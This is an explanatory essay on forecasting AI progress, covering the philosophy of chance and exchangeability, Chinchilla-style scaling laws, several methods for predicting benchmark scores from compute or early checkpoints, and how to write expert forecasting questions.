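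Several readers objected that some interpretations of quantum mechanics include fundamental chance. One pointed out that removing chance from quantum theory tends to make it more complicated. Herrmann replied that he agreed quantum mechanics gives some evidence for real chances, and that nobody should rule them out while theories containing them remain credible. He added that other versions of the theory are deterministic, and that de Finetti's theorem shows only that people can do without chances in their usual statistical reasoning.

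A reader called TAG spelled out the logic behind this concession. Subjective and objective probabilities could both exist, so evidence that people have degrees of belief is not evidence against propensities. This seems right. A successful pragmatic reduction would show that statistics makes sense without chances. That would remove one reason to believe in them, but others could remain.

The quantum objection matters less for training runs than for physics. Even if a chip's behaviour is slightly random at the quantum level, that randomness is unlikely to explain why OpenAI set records with five flagships out of six. The outsider's uncertainty comes mostly from decisions and causes they don't know about. The 75% from Laplace's rule is reasonable given that uncertainty, whether or not fundamental chances exist.

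Another reader complained to Herrmann and colleagues that subjective probability can't explain what is wrong with giving heads a 10% chance when a coin is perfectly symmetrical. Part of the answer is that someone with exchangeable beliefs and an open mind would soon learn from the tosses. But someone who gives every toss a 10% chance of heads, independently of the others, is also coherent and will never learn from the results. To criticise that person, a subjectivist needs a further standard, such as a proper scoring rule or a limit on which starting beliefs are reasonable.

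### How can results tell us about a chance?

In *De Finetti's Gambit*, Schwarz argues that people who believe in fundamental chances have a serious puzzle to solve. He asks us to imagine God creating a world that contains coin tosses. God sets the chance of heads with a dial, then chooses separately how each toss lands. Any sequence of results is compatible with any setting other than 0 or 1. If the two choices are independent, it is unclear why half the tosses landing heads should make anyone confident that the dial is near ½.

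Statisticians have a standard method for learning from results, which is Bayes' rule. For h heads and t tails,

$$Cr(\theta\mid \text{results})\;\propto\;\theta^{h}(1-\theta)^{t}\,Cr(\theta)$$

Someone who believes in fundamental chances can derive this from Bayes' theorem and two assumptions. The first is that the results are independent once θ is known. The second is the Principal Principle, which requires credence in heads to equal θ once θ is known. Schwarz accepts that the derivation is consistent, but he objects that the Principal Principle then connects two separate parts of reality with no explanation of why beliefs about one should follow beliefs about the other.

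De Finetti's approach doesn't need that connection. In the earlier example of a developer whose success rate was equally likely to be 90% or 50%, a calculation with a hidden rate gave the second run a 76% chance of setting a record if the first run had set one. But someone can get the same answer from their beliefs about results alone. If their credence is 70% that the first run sets a record and 53% that both runs do, they can divide 53% by 70% to get 76%. In general, Bayes' rule for θ follows from exchangeability and the ordinary rules of conditional probability.

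Dawid goes further and claims that only the subjective view explains why people should use frequencies to estimate probabilities. That explanation is incomplete, because exchangeable beliefs lead people to learn from frequencies, but de Finetti's theorem doesn't show that anyone should have exchangeable beliefs. A follower of de Finetti therefore has to defend a judgement of symmetry, just as a believer in chances has to defend the Principal Principle. The judgement of symmetry is easier to defend in one respect, because forecasters can discuss whether past runs resemble the next one without first agreeing on what chances are.

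### Can statements about chance be true?

If chances don't exist, it seems false that radium-227 has a half-life of 42 seconds. Schwarz thinks that de Finetti's strict view has this consequence and that it would require scientists to give up too much. He proposes to keep statements about chance while explaining them through beliefs about results. Philosophers call this kind of position quasi-realism. He builds it up in stages:

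1. **Credences about chance.** The distribution μ in de Finetti's theorem counts as a person's real credence about the chance, which is Skyrms's pragmatic reduction.
2. **Combined statements.** People also have beliefs about chances and results together. Their credence in "the rate is θ and these results occur" is the credence in θ multiplied by the probability of the results given θ. In the example of the developer, the credence that its rate is 90% and that its first run sets a record is 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%.
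3. **Assertions.** A statement about chance is true or false relative to a possible course of events paired with a possible set of chances. Saying that a coin favours heads conveys a belief that leans towards heads and that a few tosses of tails wouldn't change much.
4. **Objectivity.** Some starting beliefs are correct and others are irrational. Schwarz treats this stage as optional.

At the third stage, people can already be wrong about chances. They can coherently think that the half-life of radium-227 would be the same even if everyone believed otherwise, and they can admit that they once misjudged it. This answers another objection a reader raised to Herrmann and colleagues, that a subjectivist can't make sense of the sentence "I thought the probability was low, but it was actually high".

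Schwarz introduces the fourth stage because two scientists who see the same data could still disagree if they start from very different symmetries. One might conclude that the half-life of radium-227 is 42 seconds and the other that it is 42 years, yet surely the second scientist is objectively wrong. Schwarz suggests that only bizarre starting beliefs could lead to that conclusion, and that a theory of rationality could rule them out. But someone would then have to say which starting beliefs are correct. That may be feasible for radium, where physicists have vast amounts of data. Frontier AI has only a few years of records, so reasonable people can start from different symmetries and still disagree after seeing all the data.

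### The alternating coin

The main technical objection is that reasonable beliefs often aren't exchangeable. In *De Finetti's theorem without symmetries?*, Schwarz imagines seeing twenty tosses that alternate HTHTHT and so on. Most people would expect heads next. If the same ten heads and ten tails had come in a jumbled order, they would have no idea what was next. Exchangeability doesn't allow this difference. It requires the two sequences to be equally probable, and to remain so when heads is added to the end of each, so the forecast for the next toss must be the same after both.

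Weaker symmetries, such as partial exchangeability, don't solve the problem. Schwarz thinks a reasonable person should give some credence to many kinds of pattern, and that the resulting mixture has no useful symmetry.

He fixes this by splitting the person's beliefs into two parts. One part covers a limited list of definite patterns, such as strict alternation. The other covers the possibility that the sequence follows none of them, and de Finetti's theorem applies to that part. The theorem still applies after the listed patterns are removed, because a mixture of independent tosses gives zero probability to a sequence that alternates forever.

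Suppose someone gives 1% credence to strict alternation starting with heads. The other 99% goes to exchangeable tosses with a uniform prior for θ. After HTHTHT, the exchangeable part has given this exact sequence a probability of 1 in 140, while the alternating hypothesis gave it a probability of 1. The credence in alternation therefore rises to

$$\frac{0.01\times 1}{0.01\times 1+0.99\times \frac{1}{140}}=0.59$$

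and the forecast for heads on the next toss is 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.5, or 79%. After twenty alternating tosses, the exchangeable part gives the sequence a probability of only 1 in 3.9 million. Even someone who started with a one-in-a-million credence in alternation would now give heads about 90%.

A person can also give some credence to a Markov process, in which each result depends on the one before. Schwarz notes that independence then needs its own share of credence. Independence is a special case of a Markov process, but a smooth prior over all such processes would give it a probability of zero.

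The repair works, but the person has to list the patterns and weigh them before the theorem is any use, so exchangeability is less fundamental than de Finetti's followers sometimes suggest. In *De Finetti's Gambit*, Schwarz accepts that an ideal reasoner might have no symmetrical beliefs. One candidate for ideal starting beliefs, Solomonoff's universal prior, has very few symmetries, but no computer could calculate it. Schwarz suggests that people have symmetrical beliefs because their minds are limited. Fifty coin tosses can come out in more than a quadrillion ways, too many for a person to store a separate credence for each. Someone who treats the tosses as exchangeable with a beta prior needs to store only two numbers. If Schwarz is right, the brain represents hidden chances, which may be why they seem real.

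The objection matters for forecasts of training runs because developers' schedules can produce patterns in the gains. For example, a developer might alternate between models with new pre-training and updates that improve only the post-training, so that large and small gains alternate. The gains of OpenAI's six flagships from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 don't strictly alternate, since they were above, below, below, above, below and above the median. But six releases are too few to rule out looser patterns.

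### Deriving a rate from exchangeable gains

De Finetti's theorem also covers numerical results. De Castro and Al-Najjar (2009), in *A Subjective Foundation of Objective Probability*, state it for outcomes of almost any kind, from coin tosses to elaborate experiments. Let Y₁, Y₂ and so on be the frontier record's gains in successive years. If a forecaster judges an unending series of such gains exchangeable, then

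$$P(Y_1\le y_1,\dots,Y_n\le y_n)=\int \prod_{i=1}^{n}F(y_i)\,d\mu(F)$$

Here, F is an unknown distribution of yearly gains, and μ gives the forecaster's credences about what F is. The forecaster reasons as if each year's gain were an independent draw from F. If F has a mean, the average yearly gain would approach that mean over many years. The mean is effectively a rate of progress, but the forecaster never had to assume that such a rate existed.

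The two routes can agree exactly, as an example with invented figures shows. Rita believes in a constant underlying rate. Her best guess is 14 points a year, with a standard deviation (SD) of 3, and she thinks each year's gain scatters around the rate with an SD of 4. Edward doesn't believe in a rate. He expects each year's gain to be 14 points, with an SD of 5, and judges the years exchangeable, with a correlation of 0.36 between the gains in any two years. Both use normal distributions.

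Suppose the record then rises by 20 points in a year, 6 more than expected. Rita's estimate of the rate had a variance of 9, and the scatter has a variance of 16, so she raises her estimate by 9/25 of the surprise, from 14 to 16.2. Edward multiplies the surprise by his correlation of 0.36 and adds the result to 14, so he also expects a gain of 16.2 next year. Both now give that gain an SD of 4.7. Rita and Edward are describing the same distribution of yearly gains in two ways, so no series of results could make their forecasts differ.

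They also agree about longer periods. If m is the updated estimate of the rate, v its variance and s² the variance of the yearly scatter, the total gain over the next k years has

$$\text{mean}=km,\qquad \text{variance}=ks^2+k^2v$$

After the 20-point year, v is 5.76 and s² is 16:

| Years ahead | Expected gain | SD | SD if the years were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.2 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 32.3 | 7.4 | 6.6 |
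| 5 | 80.8 | 15.0 | 10.4 |

Edward's correlation between years has the same effect as Rita's uncertainty about the rate. If he treated the years as independent, his five-year forecast would be much too confident by his own standards.

Exchangeability doesn't determine a forecaster's numbers, though. De Castro and Al-Najjar emphasise that it guarantees the hidden parameters "and little else". A third forecaster could judge the same years exchangeable but start by expecting 8 points a year. The starting beliefs about F have to come from elsewhere, as does a prior for the rate.

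Treating yearly gains as exchangeable also assumes one particular kind of trend, in which a lucky year raises the record permanently and doesn't reduce the next year's expected gain. The least-squares line in the previous section assumes instead that records scatter around a fixed path, so an unusually high record should be followed by slower gains until the line catches up. A forecaster who wanted to match that forecast would have to judge the deviations from an unknown line exchangeable, rather than the gains. Choosing between these two models changes the forecast, unlike the disagreement between Rita and Edward.

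### Where the routes part

The equivalence holds only while the forecaster maintains the judgement of symmetry, which they may have to give up as they learn more, particularly about how progress happens. Suppose a forecaster thinks that growth in compute accounts for 8 of the 14 points gained each year, and then learns that this growth will halve. If the gains from compute are proportional to its growth, the forecast should fall to 10 points. A forecaster who still treated next year as interchangeable with past years would forecast 14.

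The forecaster can make this correction without believing in a real rate, as long as they believe that compute affects results. Compute is observable, so a follower of de Finetti can subtract its estimated effect and judge the remainder to be exchangeable. Scaling laws are the best candidate for a mechanism linking compute to results. A rate merely fitted to past records doesn't help with the correction, because it doesn't show what would change it.

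A suspected break in the trend causes a similar problem. Epoch's analysis found that the record rose about twice as fast after April 2024 as before. For simplicity, say the gains over four years were 8, 8, 15 and 15 points. If the years are exchangeable, their order doesn't matter, and a forecaster who thinks only these two gains are possible should expect about 11.5 points next year. A forecaster who thinks the faster pace will last should expect 15.

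Schwarz's repair for the alternating coin also works here. Suppose the forecaster starts with a 10% credence in a break, meaning a single lasting rise that is equally likely to come after the first, second or third year, and a 90% credence in exchangeable years with a uniform prior. The observed order has a probability of 1/3 if there is a break and 1/30 if the years are exchangeable. The credence in a break rises to 53%, and the forecast becomes 13.3 points. A forecaster who believes in a real rate would have to do much the same calculation to judge whether the rate has changed. Both forecasters need to allow for a break, because neither believing in a rate nor judging the years exchangeable does this automatically.

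Forecasters who start from different symmetries may never agree. The Bayesian argument that enough data will bring different starting beliefs together works only if neither person has ruled out what the other believes. If a coin alternated between heads and tails forever, someone with purely exchangeable beliefs would go on giving heads about 50%, while someone who had allowed for alternation would soon be almost certain of every toss. Similarly, a forecaster who always pools all years will keep underestimating a rate that has permanently increased, although by less as fast years accumulate. A realist would say these disagreements are about a fact, even if nobody can yet establish it. De Finetti would see only two sets of opinions, but could still compare how well they predicted the results.

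The philosophical views differ most about a run that happens only once. Suppose a developer trains a single model by an entirely new method and then closes. If chance is the frequency among runs of exactly this kind, the chance that the model sets a record is 0 or 1, depending on what happens. On the propensity view, the chance could be any number from 0 to 1, but there are no repeated runs to estimate it from. On the best-system account, this chance exists only if the best general theory of such things covers the run. De Finetti would ask only for a forecaster's credence, or degree of belief, that the model will set a record.

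Whether the chance is real does not change the number a forecaster should report for a single run. Someone who is certain that the chance of a record is 75% and someone who thinks it equally likely to be 60% or 90% should both forecast 75%. Their forecasts would differ only if they had to forecast another run after seeing the first result. If the single run sets a record, both get a Brier score of 0.06, as does a follower of de Finetti who forecast 75% but does not believe in objective probabilities.

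## Predicting a run from its compute and from smaller runs

Scaling laws relate a model's performance to its parameters, training data or training compute, so a forecaster can use them to adjust a forecast when a developer's compute changes. Developers fit these laws to their own small runs, while outsiders fit cruder versions to published models.

### The loss formula

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the most widely used scaling law in 2022, along with a model called Chinchilla. It predicts a model's final loss from its number of parameters N and its number of training tokens D:

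$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from limited parameters, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. Hoffmann's team estimated E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, α = 0.3392, B = 410.7 and β = 0.2849, according to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues.

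Suppose a developer has fitted these values on runs of up to a billion parameters and wants to predict a run with 100 billion. It plans to use 20 tokens per parameter throughout, a common rule of thumb. Training takes about 6ND FLOP, so each row of the table, with ten times the parameters and tokens of the row above, uses 100 times as much compute.

| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Predicted loss |
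|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.360 | 0.477 | 2.53 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 0.165 | 0.248 | 2.11 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 0.075 | 0.129 | 1.90 |

Multiplying the parameters by 100 divides the size term by 100^0.3392, or 4.8, and multiplying the data by 100 divides the data term by 3.7. This lowers the loss from 2.53 to 1.90, so the typical (geometric mean) probability the model gives to the correct token rises from 8% to 15%. The second hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by only half as much as the first.

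### Fitting the formula on small runs

To estimate the five constants, a developer trains many small models with different values of N and D and looks for the constants that best reproduce their losses. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which compares the logarithms of the predicted and actual losses using a Huber penalty. This penalty squares small gaps but grows only in proportion to large ones, so a few odd runs can't dominate the fit. Because a computer search for the best constants can get stuck on a poor answer, Hoffmann's team started the search from each of 4,500 points on a grid chosen by rule of thumb and kept the best result.

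The constants are less certain than they look when written to four decimal places. When Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula to 240 data points from the original study, they got a β of 0.366 instead of 0.285. They repeated the fit on 4,000 resampled versions of the data and concluded that chance couldn't explain the difference. With their β, a hundredfold increase in data would divide the data term by 5.4 instead of 3.7.

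The formula also implies how a developer should divide compute between parameters and data. Loss is lowest when N grows in proportion to compute raised to the power β/(α + β). With 10,000 times the compute, a developer using the original estimate of this exponent (0.454) would train a model about 65 times as large, and one using the refitted estimate (0.513) would train a model about 112 times as large.

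An earlier scaling law, which Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, implied yet another way to divide compute. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) recounts how later researchers traced the disagreement to details such as whether to count the parameters that convert tokens into numbers, and how to tune the optimizer at each size. The paper also found that Chinchilla's recommended division of compute holds under various changes to the analysis. This is reassuring for a developer choosing a design, but a forecast of the loss depends on all five constants and on using the same recipe at every size.

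### The GPT-4 prediction

If the number of tokens per parameter is fixed, compute determines both N and D, and a simpler formula is usually adequate:

$$L(C)=aC^{b}+c$$

Here b is negative and c is the irreducible loss. OpenAI used this formula to predict GPT-4's loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it fitted the formula to models trained with the same methods and at most about a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after the run began, without using partial results, and reported that the prediction was highly accurate.

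This is impressive given the size of the extrapolation, but it is one success, which OpenAI chose to publish. The company had also spent much of the project developing training methods that behaved predictably at different scales. A developer that changes its methods between the small runs and the large one can't expect the same accuracy.

### Why loss does not settle benchmark scores

Loss is an average over every token in a text, and most tokens have little to do with any particular benchmark. A model can lower its loss by getting better at predicting punctuation or common phrases without getting better at physics. Two models with nearly the same loss can therefore have quite different benchmark scores.

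Even the loss on the right answers can fall without the score improving. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a multiple-choice question a probability of 1% and a wrong answer 2%. After more training, the probabilities rise to 3% and 4%. The loss on the right answer has fallen a lot, but the model still picks the wrong one. The score changes only when the right answer becomes the most probable.

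*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) ranked 18 reasoning models by their loss on general web text and compared that ranking with their rankings on six hard benchmarks. The average rank correlation was only 0.36, where 1 would be perfect agreement. However, the models came from different developers and had different post-training, and loss is more informative when comparing models trained with the same recipe.

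### From small runs to scores

One remedy is to predict a more relevant loss first. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, trained a "ladder" of 16 small models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They used the Chinchilla formula to predict a larger model's loss on the correct answers to a benchmark, and then an S-shaped curve to convert that loss into a score. Training the ladder took less than 1% of the compute used for the two models they wanted to predict, which had 7 billion and 13 billion parameters.

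On four of the eight benchmarks, the predictions were within about two points of the actual scores. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the researchers predicted that the larger model would score 51.3%, and it scored 51.6%. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, they predicted 52.7% and it scored 63.8%. The first step had overestimated the loss and the second had underestimated the score that goes with a given loss, so both errors made the prediction too low. The average error across all eight benchmarks was about four points. The researchers left out two other benchmarks on which the small models did not improve steadily, and including them would probably have raised the average error.

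Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skip the loss and predict the score directly from compute:

$$-\ln Q=\frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

Q is the score after a correction for guessing. On a test with four options per question, guessing gives 25%, so a raw score of 70% becomes (70 − 25)/75, or 60%. Suppose Q is 50% with 10²¹ FLOP and 60% with 10²². Then −ln Q falls from 0.693 to 0.511, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies −ln Q by 0.74. The formula predicts a Q of 69% with 10²³ FLOP and 76% with 10²⁴.

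The researchers, who worked at Apple, fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and tested it on runs up to 6.7 times as large. Its average error across twelve benchmarks was 1.5 points, compared with 4.4 and 4.7 for two versions of the two-stage method. The researchers think the two-stage method does worse because its second stage amplifies errors from the first.

Bhagia and colleagues had found instead that two stages gave better predictions on the benchmarks they cared about most. The studies differ in how far they extrapolated. In Bhagia and colleagues' study, the largest ladder model used about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the two target models used roughly 80 and 200 times as much. The direct method's success over a factor of 6.7 is good evidence for short extrapolations but doesn't show that it would predict better than two stages over a factor of 200.

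### Forecasting a run that has already started

Once a run is under way, its checkpoints provide evidence unavailable from small runs. But early checkpoints often score no better than guessing on hard benchmarks, so there is no trend to extrapolate.

Patel and colleagues get around this by using solutions already written by experts, either people or stronger models. They feed a solution to the unfinished model and look at the probabilities it gives each next token. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still rank the expert's next token among its five most likely, and it does so more often as training goes on. They combine ten such measures with eight ways of weighting the tokens to get 80 "proxy metrics". For each benchmark, they choose the metric that extrapolates best within the early part of the run.

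They tested this on OLMo-3-7B, which has many public checkpoints. Using checkpoints from the first 80,000 training steps, they predicted scores at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far into training. The average error over ten benchmarks was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for a prediction from loss and 5.5 for one from compute. But the proxy gave the best prediction on only five of the ten, and on OpenBookQA it was off by 6.9 points while the prediction from compute was almost exact. All ten were fairly easy multiple-choice tests, and the experiment covered a single run. With 80 metrics to choose from, a metric can also look good early in training by luck.

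In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to make the forecast instead of choosing a formula. They trained it on 9,504 learning curves, which show how scores on 66 tasks changed during each of 144 past runs. The network predicts the scores for the rest of a new run from the scores in the first 20% of training and the probabilities that the model being trained gives to individual tokens in a sample of text.

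The network's average error was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for an S-shaped curve based on loss, even though the researchers gave that curve the true future loss. The network also did well on models of up to 12 billion parameters, although it had learned from models of at most one billion. Its 80% prediction intervals contained 77.6% of the actual scores, so they were only slightly too narrow. About nine-tenths of the improvement came from learning from past curves, and the rest came from the token probabilities.

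This is close to applying the exchangeability judgement to whole learning curves. The network's forecasts are good if the new run develops much as earlier runs did, which is more plausible for small open models than for a frontier run with a new method.

| Method | What it uses | How far it extrapolated in compute | Average error (points) | Alternatives on the same test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model ladder (Bhagia and colleagues) | 16 small runs and the loss on correct answers | About 80 and 200 times | 3.8 and 4.2 | – |
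| Direct fit (Krajewski and colleagues) | Compute of smaller runs | Up to 6.7 times | 1.5 | 4.4 to 4.7 (two-stage) |
| Proxy metrics (Patel and colleagues) | Expert solutions and early checkpoints | About 18 times | 2.4 | 5.9 (loss), 5.5 (compute) |
| Neural network (Hu and colleagues) | Past learning curves and the first 20% of the run | Up to 5 times | 2.0 | 3.6 (loss) |

The errors in different rows aren't directly comparable, because the benchmarks and distances differ. Hu and colleagues also averaged their errors over all the later checkpoints, including those soon after the forecast, which are easier to predict than the final one. All four studies mainly predicted how models of at most 17 billion parameters would do on multiple-choice questions or short problems.

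### Regression on published models

An outsider who can't train small versions of a frontier model can forecast its results from other developers' finished models. In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), Epoch AI used the Chinchilla formula to estimate the loss of 36 models from their published parameter and token counts. It then calculated how much compute a model with the ideal ratio of parameters to tokens would need to reach each loss, and fitted an S-shaped curve from this adjusted compute to benchmark scores.

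To test the method, Epoch hid the larger models and predicted their scores from those of the smaller ones. When the hidden models had ten times the compute, its predictions of overall scores on large collections of tasks were off by an average of six points. Scores on single tasks were harder to predict. More than half of those predictions were within 10%, but a few were badly wrong because scores jumped suddenly.

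One curve for everybody ignores the fact that some developers get more out of their compute than others. In 2024, Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto proposed observational scaling laws, which allow for this. They start from a table of many models' scores on many benchmarks and find the weighted combination of scores that accounts for most of the differences between models. This single number, the first principal component, captured about 80% of the variation. In simplified form, their method relates this capability S to compute separately for each model family f and then converts it into a score:

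$$S=a_f+b_f\log C,\qquad \text{score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(uS+v)}}$$

The second equation is the same for every family, so researchers can estimate it using models from many developers. The latent-variable model of Cai and colleagues is similar, with several skills and partial pooling.

For a new family, however, a forecaster can't estimate a_f and b_f until some of its models have benchmark scores. Using an old family's values instead leaves out whatever the developer has learned since. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) points out that this would make forecasts of future scores too low.

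### Attainable scores at a given compute

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimate the score a developer could reach with a given amount of pre-training compute and good post-training. For each benchmark, they fit an S-shaped curve that 98% of models should fall on or below. The fitting penalty is 49 times as large for a point above the curve as for one the same distance below it, which pushes the curve up towards the best models. They call this approach prescriptive scaling.

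They estimate that a run using 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly smaller than the largest run in the first table, can reach 83% on IFEval (following instructions), 54% on hard problems from the MATH benchmark, and 42% on GPQA (graduate-level science). A forecaster should treat these scores as near the top of the range for such a run, since most models score lower.

To test whether the curves hold for later models, the researchers divided models released up to March 2025 into four periods, fitted the curves to each period and checked them on the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of later models under the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. This is a loose standard, because only 2% of models should beat the curve, so an error of two points means that either twice as many did or none did. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the error was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for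 a flat line that ignored compute.

The test also included only later models whose compute was within the range of the earlier ones. It therefore supports predictions about new models within that range, but a frontier run usually exceeds it.

Mathematics didn't follow the pattern. The researchers estimate that the attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on the MATH problems between the earliest and latest models in their data. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. Because better training methods can raise scores this much at a fixed size, a curve based on size or compute needs frequent refitting, especially for reasoning tasks.

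### Apollo's six methods

Pimpale and colleagues, working with the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, compared six ways of forecasting the best benchmark score at a given time. Each method starts from either a model's training compute or its release date, and predicts the score either directly or by first predicting a general measure of capability. That measure is either the first principal component or the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers.

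They backtested the methods on 38 models and six benchmarks, always fitting to earlier models and predicting later ones. The table gives the root-mean-square error for frontier models, in percentage points:

| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

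A model's release date gave better forecasts than its compute whenever the forecasting method had an intermediate step. The researchers suggest this is because the date reflects improvements in methods as well as growth in compute. But the evidence is thin, because there were few frontier models to predict and some test periods lasted only two months.

For their forecasts, they predicted Elo from date and then benchmark scores from Elo, because nearly every frontier model had an Elo rating, while developers no longer disclosed most training compute. They expected that by January 2026 a model with a simple set of tools would solve 54% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and one with the best available set-up would solve 87%. (Their list of contributions gives slightly different figures, 55% and 85%.) They forecast a large difference because Claude 3.5 Sonnet had solved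 about 33% in their own simple set-up and 62% in the best public one.

At the turn of the year, Claude Opus 4.5 was one of the leading models on the benchmark. Anthropic had reported a score of about 81% for it, and the benchmark's own leaderboard listed about 74% in a minimal set-up with only a command line. The high forecast was therefore about six points above the reported score, and the low one was about 20 points below the leaderboard score. The gap between simple and elaborate set-ups had shrunk to a few points, probably because developers had trained their models to work as agents, so extra tools improved scores less.

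The score of 81% in January was still consistent with the high forecast, which predicted 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. In Apollo Research's summary, also titled *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, some of the researchers had already said the low forecast might be too cautious because the method didn't allow for models that use more compute while answering.

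Later findings about the benchmark make this comparison less meaningful, because a forecast could be right or wrong for reasons that have little to do with programming ability. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that OpenAI had audited 138 problems that models often failed, and that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a programmer who solved everything correctly might score only around 84%. The Apollo forecast assumed a maximum of 100%. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, which would push scores up.

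### What compute leaves out

An outsider's uncertainty about a run's compute makes the forecast less certain. In the invented example for the direct formula, a run with 10²² FLOP was expected to score 60%. If the forecaster knows the compute only to within a factor of three, the prediction ranges from 55% to 64%, before allowing for error in the formula.

Most of these formulas also count only pre-training compute, leaving out the compute used for reinforcement learning and for generating answers. This omission mattered little when pre-training accounted for nearly all the compute, but it became a serious problem with reasoning models.

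Training compute alone can mispredict a model's results, and GPT-5 is probably the clearest example. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, most likely because extra post-training offered better returns at the time. A formula based only on training compute would have ranked GPT-5 below GPT-4.5, but GPT-5 set a frontier record, which GPT-4.5 never did.

Defenders of scaling laws can fairly reply that the formulas apply only to a fixed recipe. Within one recipe, more compute still gives a lower loss, and GPT-5 used a different recipe from GPT-4.5. But this doesn't help outsiders much, because developers seldom keep a recipe for long or announce every change.

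Researchers can also add the missing inputs. Krajewski and colleagues extended their formula to cover a model that gets k attempts at a programming problem and succeeds if any attempt works:

$$\ln(-\ln Q)=\ln A+\alpha\ln C+\beta\ln k+\delta\,\ln C\,\ln k$$

In this version α is negative. The last term lets the benefit of extra attempts rise or fall as training compute grows, and in the data it rose. The average error on held-out cases was 2.8 points. The formula doesn't cover another way of using compute to answer, in which a model reasons at length before giving a single answer.

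### Abilities that appear abruptly

Some benchmark scores stay near zero as models grow and then rise steeply. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues called abilities that appear this way "emergent" and argued that they can't be predicted from the results of small models. If this is common, a forecaster could predict a run's loss very accurately and still be surprised by what the model can do.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps often come from the way researchers score the task. Suppose each problem on a test has ten steps, and a model gets credit only if it does all ten correctly. If its success rate on each step is 50%, it will solve about 0.1% of the problems. At 80% per step it will solve about 11%, and at 95% about 60%. The score rises sharply even if the success rate per step improves gradually, and giving partial credit would show that gradual improvement.

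This explains many of the jumps, but forecasting is still hard because people often care about the whole task. A forecaster who expects the model to get 88% of steps right when it actually gets 92% right is off by only four percentage points, but will predict that the model solves 28% of the problems when it actually solves 43%.

Zhengxiao Du and colleagues argued in 2024 that some jumps are real and occur when a model's pre-training loss falls below a certain threshold. If so, a good forecast of the loss would help predict when an ability appears, but only once the threshold is known from an earlier model that crossed it.

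Forecasters can handle sudden jumps in task scores by measuring something smoother, such as the loss on correct answers that the model ladder uses, or by forecasting averages over many tasks, where the jumps partly cancel out. Neither fully solves the problem. According to Patel and colleagues, a 2025 study by Nicholas Lourie and colleagues found that only a minority of scaling laws for individual tasks extrapolate reliably. Krajewski and colleagues fit their formula only to runs that score at least five points above guessing, and Epoch AI found that its method needs some earlier progress on a benchmark. When every existing model scores near zero, a forecaster has to rely on expert judgement, or on language models that predict scores from a description of the task.

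## Asking experts and combining their answers

Forecasters can ask experts about a future result even when there is no trend to extrapolate. Experts can also consider things that formulas leave out, such as a promising new training method. But they may misunderstand the question, copy one another or all make the same mistake, so a good procedure has to limit these problems.

### From a question to a set of forecasts

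The organiser starts by writing a question that will have exactly one answer. A good example is Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026), which concerns Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions on more than 100 subjects. The organisers name the web page and column that will supply the score, say roughly what time of day they will read it, and give the best score at the start of February, 38.3%.

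A rule for which systems count is also useful. Manifold's market on the top ECI score of 2026 excludes systems that have an unfair advantage over the people who took the same tests, for example because software marks many attempts and keeps the best one. The market also names the person who will settle disputes. Careful rules can still fail, and the forecasting site Metaculus annulled the part of *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks before September 2026?* about the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The question had 143 forecasters.

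Broader questions are harder to write. In a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR wanted to ask whether AI progress would triple in speed. The researchers had to define progress as growth in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as extra compute. They asked whether some two-year period before 2029 would see as much relative growth as the six years from 2018 to 2024. Some participants still seemed to interpret the question differently. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, Sempere suggests asking several overlapping questions about a vague concept and combining them into an index, though this costs more and bores the forecasters.

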